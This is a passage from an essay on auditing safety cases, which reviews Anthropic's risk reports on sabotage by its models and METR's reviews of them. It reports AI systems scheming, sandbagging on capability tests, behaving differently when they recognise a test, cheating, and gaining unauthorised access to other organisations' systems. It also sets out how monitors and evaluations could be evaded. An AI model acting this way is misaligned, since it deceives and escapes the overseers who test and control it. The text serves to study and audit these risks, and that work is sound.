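The last row shows a limit of the procedure. The probe helped produce another piece of evidence, but diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation don't usually record links between pieces of evidence. Kelly and McDermid say engineers need a separate record of those links. They also found that tracing changes by hand is practical only for trivially simple cases, and built a software tool to alert engineers to each possible effect.

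A safety margin, like the gap between 4% and 5% in the first row, makes an argument easier to maintain because it can absorb a change before the change affects the claims that depend on it. A second line of evidence that is enough by itself, like the reactor's tests, also helps. Both take extra work, but a company that designs its safety case to barely pass will have to reopen more of it at each release.

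### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, mostly for cars, defence and aviation. The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All 19 had relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Only five described examining each inference separately. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, often drawn from standards such as UL 4600. Two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 viewed such methods negatively.

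The most striking evidence for defeaters comes from one participant, whose company had been producing safety cases for each release of its product. When staff began to search for doubts, they found about 25 problems they hadn't seen before, and they couldn't easily fix around 12 of them. This is one person's account with no comparison group, and an ordinary fresh review might have found some of the same problems. But 25 is a lot to have missed after producing several safety cases.

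Reviews are popular partly because they are familiar, and one participant thought the industry trusted them too much. The main barrier to using any method was extra work, which 13 participants mentioned. Twelve said published guidance was inadequate. Seven mentioned problems with safety culture, including organisations that avoid assessing a case because the result might create more work.

Diemert and colleagues also asked what people did with the results. Fourteen had used them to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy it. Doubts found in an audit can't change that decision unless they reach the person making it. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so the sample may well include a larger share of enthusiasts than the industry does. Even in this group, only six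 described the assurance case as something to keep updating throughout a system's life.

### What the AI versions lack

Frontier AI developers have had less practice with safety cases than engineers in other industries, and Feakins and colleagues think the developers' cases leave out much of the work that should come before the argument. Engineers in those industries begin by listing hazards, then try to eliminate each one, reduce the risk from those they can't eliminate, and record who accepts the remaining risk. They keep this record in a hazard log for as long as the system is in use.

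AI safety cases tend to start at a later stage. They often concentrate on catastrophes, which leaves it unclear when a smaller problem becomes a hazard worth recording. For example, if a model pursues a slightly wrong goal, the developer might log it at once or only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues also criticise an AI safety case for placing evidence directly beneath a claim without explaining why the evidence is enough. They object to treating a developer's organisation and culture as relevant mainly to weak systems, since a careless organisation is more worrying when its systems are powerful.

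They sketch an alternative that covers two hazards, deceptive AI and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer gives evidence about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. An auditor could use this evidence to look for decisions that testing the finished model can't reveal, such as what the developer removed from the training data.

The sketch is less helpful on how much remaining risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the rest. That could be reasonable for a faulty component if the failures were minor. But if a rate of 1% carried over to ordinary use, the model would scheme in 10,000 of every million tasks, and it could choose the tasks where it would do the most harm. The risk owner would need to know how much harm the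 worst cases could do. The older methods would help AI companies organise evidence and assign responsibility, but they can't supply the missing evidence about a model's intentions.

Their advice to consider the whole life of a system is also in some tension with dividing a safety case into modules. They warn that a separate safety case for one stage, such as the first stage of training, could hide how that stage affects later ones. Contracts between modules can record known effects, but auditors have to look for the rest, which is a good reason to make one person responsible for the whole argument.

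### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Someone arguing that a system is safe may notice the evidence for safety and overlook the evidence against it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that military safety cases generally, not just the Nimrod's, were written to argue that equipment was safe instead of to find what might make it unsafe. Auditors then checked that people had followed the process and paid little attention to whether the argument was good. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about audits that followed paper trails.

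Leveson has suggested that safety cases may do harm even if we ignore their cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some of the objections rest on false premises, but they accept that there is little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases. Critics can point to some vivid accidents and supporters to long experience, but neither side has a good comparison between similar systems with and without safety cases.

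The other two accidents suggest that the bias doesn't depend on the document. The Ariane board criticised the project's general belief that software was correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended the opposite assumption. AECL's engineers also trusted their software too much. If a company abolished its safety cases, its staff would still form opinions about whether the system was safe, and outsiders would have less to check. But a long document can make a weak opinion look well supported, and the Nimrod's safety case reassured people who should have been worried.

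Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The new name would probably have made little difference to H73, because somebody had already identified and listed the danger. The safety case therefore had, in effect, an unresolved defeater, and three organisations let the case through.

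His other proposals deal with this more directly. He wanted short documents, written within the organisation, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. Nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped to write its safety case, and few there knew it existed. The Ariane board wanted reviewers from outside the project, and asked them to consider the substance of arguments instead of checking that someone had done the verification. An organisation can follow both recommendations by having insiders write the case and outsiders challenge it. For an AI company, the insiders should include the people who train the model and the staff who use it daily, since they are the most likely to have seen it behave oddly.

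Outside reviewers need more than independence, as QinetiQ showed. They also need time, access to the evidence and some reason to look for faults, and the company shouldn't be able to close a defeater just because the launch date has arrived. A rule against signing a safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard is still marked open would have stopped the Nimrod's at the handover meeting. Someone would also have needed to check how the Ministry's team later came to call H73 tolerable, because people under pressure can close a hazard by changing its label.

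## Auditing a real case: Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several long arguments that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR has reviewed them, usually with access to unpublished material. Unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, METR read the arguments closely, and its reviews help show which parts the rest depend on.

Anthropic calls these documents risk reports rather than safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that "safety case" might imply that the report shows the risk is below a level set in advance, when it only estimates the risk. Risk reports still consist of claims, evidence and assumptions, so an auditor can trace them in the same way as safety cases.

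### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

The pilot report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, and made three general claims about the model:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require it to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
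- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, though it may behave badly in rare, isolated cases.

Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as undermining safety research or inserting hidden flaws into code. For each, it estimated how much reassurance came from the model's abilities and goals, the company's safeguards, and anything specific to that route. The safeguards included automatic monitoring of most internal coding sessions and both human and automated code review. Anthropic didn't consider any of these measures a strong source of assurance on its own.

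The claim about Claude Opus 4's ability also supports the argument's other claims, which look separate from it. If the model is unreliable, its attempts at sabotage will often fail visibly, so staff should notice them. If it can't hide what it is doing, tests that found no dangerous goals are more trustworthy. Simple safeguards are also enough for a model that can't evade them. Anthropic acknowledged this dependence and warned that a substantial weakening of any one claim could substantially increase the risk.

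One experiment shows why the claim about concealment was plausible. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 an innocent main task and a harmful side task, and a monitor tried to catch it doing the side task. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task.

The model might have been pretending to be incompetent. Anthropic answered that reliability had improved gradually from one model to the next. For the weakness to be fake, models would have had to go quickly from truly unreliable to both reliable and willing to hide it. Assuming that this didn't happen is a small version of the continuity assumption in Google DeepMind's plan.

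### What METR found in the pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. It agreed with the claim about ability and "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals.

METR's main objection was that a model might not need to write about a bad goal to hide it. Training could teach it to avoid the subject, much as a person can learn to avoid a topic without deciding to each time. Anthropic's evidence concerned concealment during complex tasks, but recognising a test and behaving well might be simple. The claim about concealment therefore didn't cover this case, and the claim about goals needed it to.

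METR also thought Anthropic put too much weight on exercises in which auditors caught faults planted in models. Those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so catching them gave little reason to expect auditors to catch rare or subtle ones.

For two of the nine routes, sabotaging safety research and corrupting the training data of future models, METR couldn't tell how Anthropic had determined the complexity of the actions the model would need to take. That complexity probably depends on the company's precautions, since a task that is too hard for a model in a well-protected company might be easy in a careless one. The argument from limited ability therefore relies partly on the safeguards.

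The most useful finding came from a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. Such penalties could make the model's written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first replied that the penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic staff investigated and found that they might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report, blamed internal miscommunication and changed how it trained newer models.

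This affected more than one support, because people read the model's reasoning when they test its goals, test its ability to conceal things and monitor it in use. The correction didn't settle the matter for good, as the August 2026 report has a section on the same kind of problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes that problem as exposing the reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

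METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview when it published its review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review and with a separate internal one, though they didn't endorse every concern and thought more discussion could have resolved some disagreements.

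### Claude Opus 4.6 and the loss of a clear limit

In February 2026, Anthropic made four claims about Claude Opus 4.6. Its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals. Its assessment had found no evidence of such goals. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans made ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards were in place.

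METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR was "uncertain" whether the model could hide bad goals, and thought several other claims needed better evidence.

One of METR's two main objections was about the tests of the model's goals. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without studying in detail whether the model recognised them as tests, and how that changed its behaviour. Other testing had found minor misbehaviour, such as cheating, that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and METR took this as a sign that there might be more. Anthropic hadn't given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

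METR's other objection was that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do alone was a small survey of its employees, which METR didn't expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities. METR wanted predictions that could turn out false, such as which long tasks the model would fail at. Anthropic had also found that Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so.

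Anthropic privately told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's performance. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. This seems the right way to treat a correction, because a mistake in one of a laboratory's results is some evidence of mistakes in its others, even when the mistake made the model look more dangerous.

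METR also relied on evidence from outside the argument it was reviewing. In its summary of the review, METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence depends on somebody looking for incidents. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR.

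The January case happened in testing, so METR was still right about public use. But when METR wrote its review, the lack of known incidents partly reflected how thoroughly anyone had searched.

### How being tested affects several supports at once

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is the clearest common cause in these arguments. It could weaken each of the following:

- **Tests of goals.** The model could behave well in the scenarios and differently elsewhere.
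- **Tests of ability.** It could do badly on purpose, so that developers underestimate what it can do. Anthropic thought this would serve few strategic ends, since a weak model gets fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, because a model might benefit from misleading researchers about the trend and waiting.
- **Tests of monitoring.** A monitor that catches bad behaviour in staged attempts may be less effective if the real attempts look different.
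- **Experience with earlier models.** If an earlier model also recognised its tests, its good results give less reason to trust its successor.

In Claude Opus 4's audit, about 5% of conversations contained clear written signs that the model recognised it was in a test. Anthropic saw little change in behaviour in those cases, and was partly reassured by having used many different kinds of test. Some tests used a second model that kept changing the scenario until it provoked bad behaviour, which makes it harder for a model to prepare a good answer. Variety helps cover gaps in any one test, but it helps less if the model can recognise most of them. The 5% also excludes any tests that the model recognised without writing anything about it, which METR worried about.

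### Evidence from other models and other teams

Each report used evidence about earlier models to support claims about newer ones, and stated some conditions for doing so.

| What Anthropic carried over | Condition | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models were unreliable, so Claude Opus 4's weakness is probably genuine | Broadly similar design, scale and training | METR agreed about the weakness, but couldn't directly verify the estimates of scale |
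| The pilot's conclusion also applies to Claude Opus 4.1 | Similar capabilities and risks | METR agreed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 is similar, so Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have dangerous goals | No dramatic effect from changes in scale and training | METR thought the changes too large for strong assurance |
| The conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 also applies to other near-future models | A list of claims stays true | METR mostly agreed, but wanted another claim on the list |

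The extra claim was that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. This matters because another developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. A new contract with such a developer could make the old argument out of date, which would be a reopening event even though the model had not changed.

Anthropic said that its pilot didn't cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Such limits are easy to leave out, and the Ariane engineers might have saved their rocket by stating theirs.

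For the move from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, METR asked for experiments showing that similar changes in scale and training hadn't altered earlier models' alignment. Without such experiments, the claim that a new model resembles its predecessor is an assumption about the effects of training, however well the predecessor behaved.

A report can also claim more about safeguards than its evidence supports. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic corrected a passage about red-teaming (deliberately looking for weaknesses). Staff had red-teamed one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The correction narrowed the claim but didn't change the test result.

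In the first three cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had switched off its models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so it was relying on a third party's test environment to keep them away from real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because that environment was misconfigured. In a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

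### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* mainly covered two models as they stood on July 15: Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. Its section on misalignment made eight claims. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects a model's behaviour across most situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in certain situations.

| Subject | Anthropic's claims |
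|---|---|
| Ability | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Tendencies | Known misalignment will probably do little harm; unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely; unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment will probably do little harm |
| Safeguards | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only somewhat likely to do so if it is unknown and pervasive |
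| Completeness | The list of threats is sufficient; the risk from somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low |

Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the methods people use to test and control it. Many of the other claims take the form "we would probably have seen signs of this, and we haven't". This reasoning works only if the models can't hide the signs.

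Of the claims about tendencies, the one about unknown, pervasive misalignment matters most, because Anthropic was least confident that safeguards would cope with such misalignment. Anthropic concluded that it was "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones each suggested that it was "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the new models' training each suggested that it was "somewhat unlikely".

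The earlier models' record and the new assessment aren't independent, though, because both assume that misalignment would have shown itself.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that two checks would each miss this 30% of the time. A model without the problem always passes both. If the checks miss independently, two passes reduce the 10% to about 1%. Now suppose that a misaligned model has a 20% chance of having strong covert capabilities, which would let it pass both checks. If each check still misses 30% of the time overall, two passes reduce the 10% only to about 2.3%. For a more capable model with a 50% chance of such capabilities, the figure is about 5.3%, even though the checks are the same.

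For most sabotage inside the company, the argument about safeguards also depends on a chain of four assumptions: a misaligned model would make several attempts, many of them would happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. The first assumption is about how the model would behave, so the argument about safeguards isn't entirely independent of the claims about the model's abilities and tendencies.

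Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also listed four limitations of its argument. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than it thought, and some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expected.

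### METR's October 2026 review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on training having aligned the models or on safeguards stopping them.

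The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, so a finding of low risk from those methods is weak evidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the safeguards too much.

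The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company but didn't change their conclusions.

Their verdict affects the whole argument. Anthropic could offer limited abilities, good tendencies and working safeguards as three reasons for confidence, but these reasons aren't independent. While the models can't carry out or conceal complex sabotage, the risk is low even if their goals are bad, so the other two reasons add fairly little. Once the models can, tests of their goals become less trustworthy and monitors become less likely to catch them. The extra support is therefore weakest when people most need it. Under the strict rule that chemical engineers use for protective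 layers, most of it wouldn't earn separate credit.

This doesn't make the conclusion about the July models wrong. Limited ability can be a good reason to think a system is safe, and it may be enough by itself. But it is a poor reason to expect the next system to be safe, because developers are working hard to remove the limits.

The remaining limit is also getting harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities from the results. The model did sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That limit is much higher than the "tens of minutes" in the pilot report, and METR had to infer it partly from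 trends and information supplied by Anthropic.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the length of task AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures that length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If Anthropic's models followed this trend, the length grew by about 85% between July 15, the date the risk report describes, and October 20, when METR published its review. So a risk report that depends on models having limited capabilities needs to expire soon after the date it describes.

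Some kinds of evidence could provide more independent support. Evidence that training gives a model no incentive to acquire dangerous goals doesn't depend on the model being bad at hiding them. But for Claude Opus 4.6, METR objected that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning when other stages of training could also cause misalignment. Interpretability might also help. Anthropic made no significant use of it in assessing Claude Opus 4, but included it in the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and expected it to give firmer assurance against models that undermine their tests. Limits on what a model can access may also hold up better than a monitor, which works only if the model fails to deceive it.

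Anthropic had begun to respond to the incidents before METR's October review appeared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. The slowdown could give staff more time to build better checks before capabilities grow, but it doesn't make the existing checks more independent.

### What outside readers can check

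METR later got far more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In the resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

But readers can't follow much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and included a table of the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the 2025 pilot, METR had found the redactions small and reasonable.

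An outsider who relies on METR's conclusion is trusting METR's judgement. That may be sensible, but the outsider can complete only part of an audit, because redactions prevent them from tracing the claim all the way to its evidence. Cotra complains more broadly that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute. She adds that it's hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. Giving auditors more access won't solve that problem if nobody has agreed on what evidence would count.

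### Whether other companies state their assumptions

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company states the assumptions its safeguards depend on. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even the highest-scoring company could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices found among the twelve.

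These scores are not directly comparable with METR's reviews, because a framework sets out what a company intends to do for future models, whereas a risk report makes claims about particular ones. A company could state its assumptions well in one and badly in the other. Still, a framework is a good place to state assumptions such as monitoring's dependence on models' written reasoning being honest, because staff can then check them for every new model.

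A report earns credit on such a scale for stating an assumption, whether or not the assumption is true. Anthropic could have written in 2025 that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning, and a scorer who saw only the document would have had no reason to object. METR found the problem by asking Anthropic how it knew the pressure was negligible.
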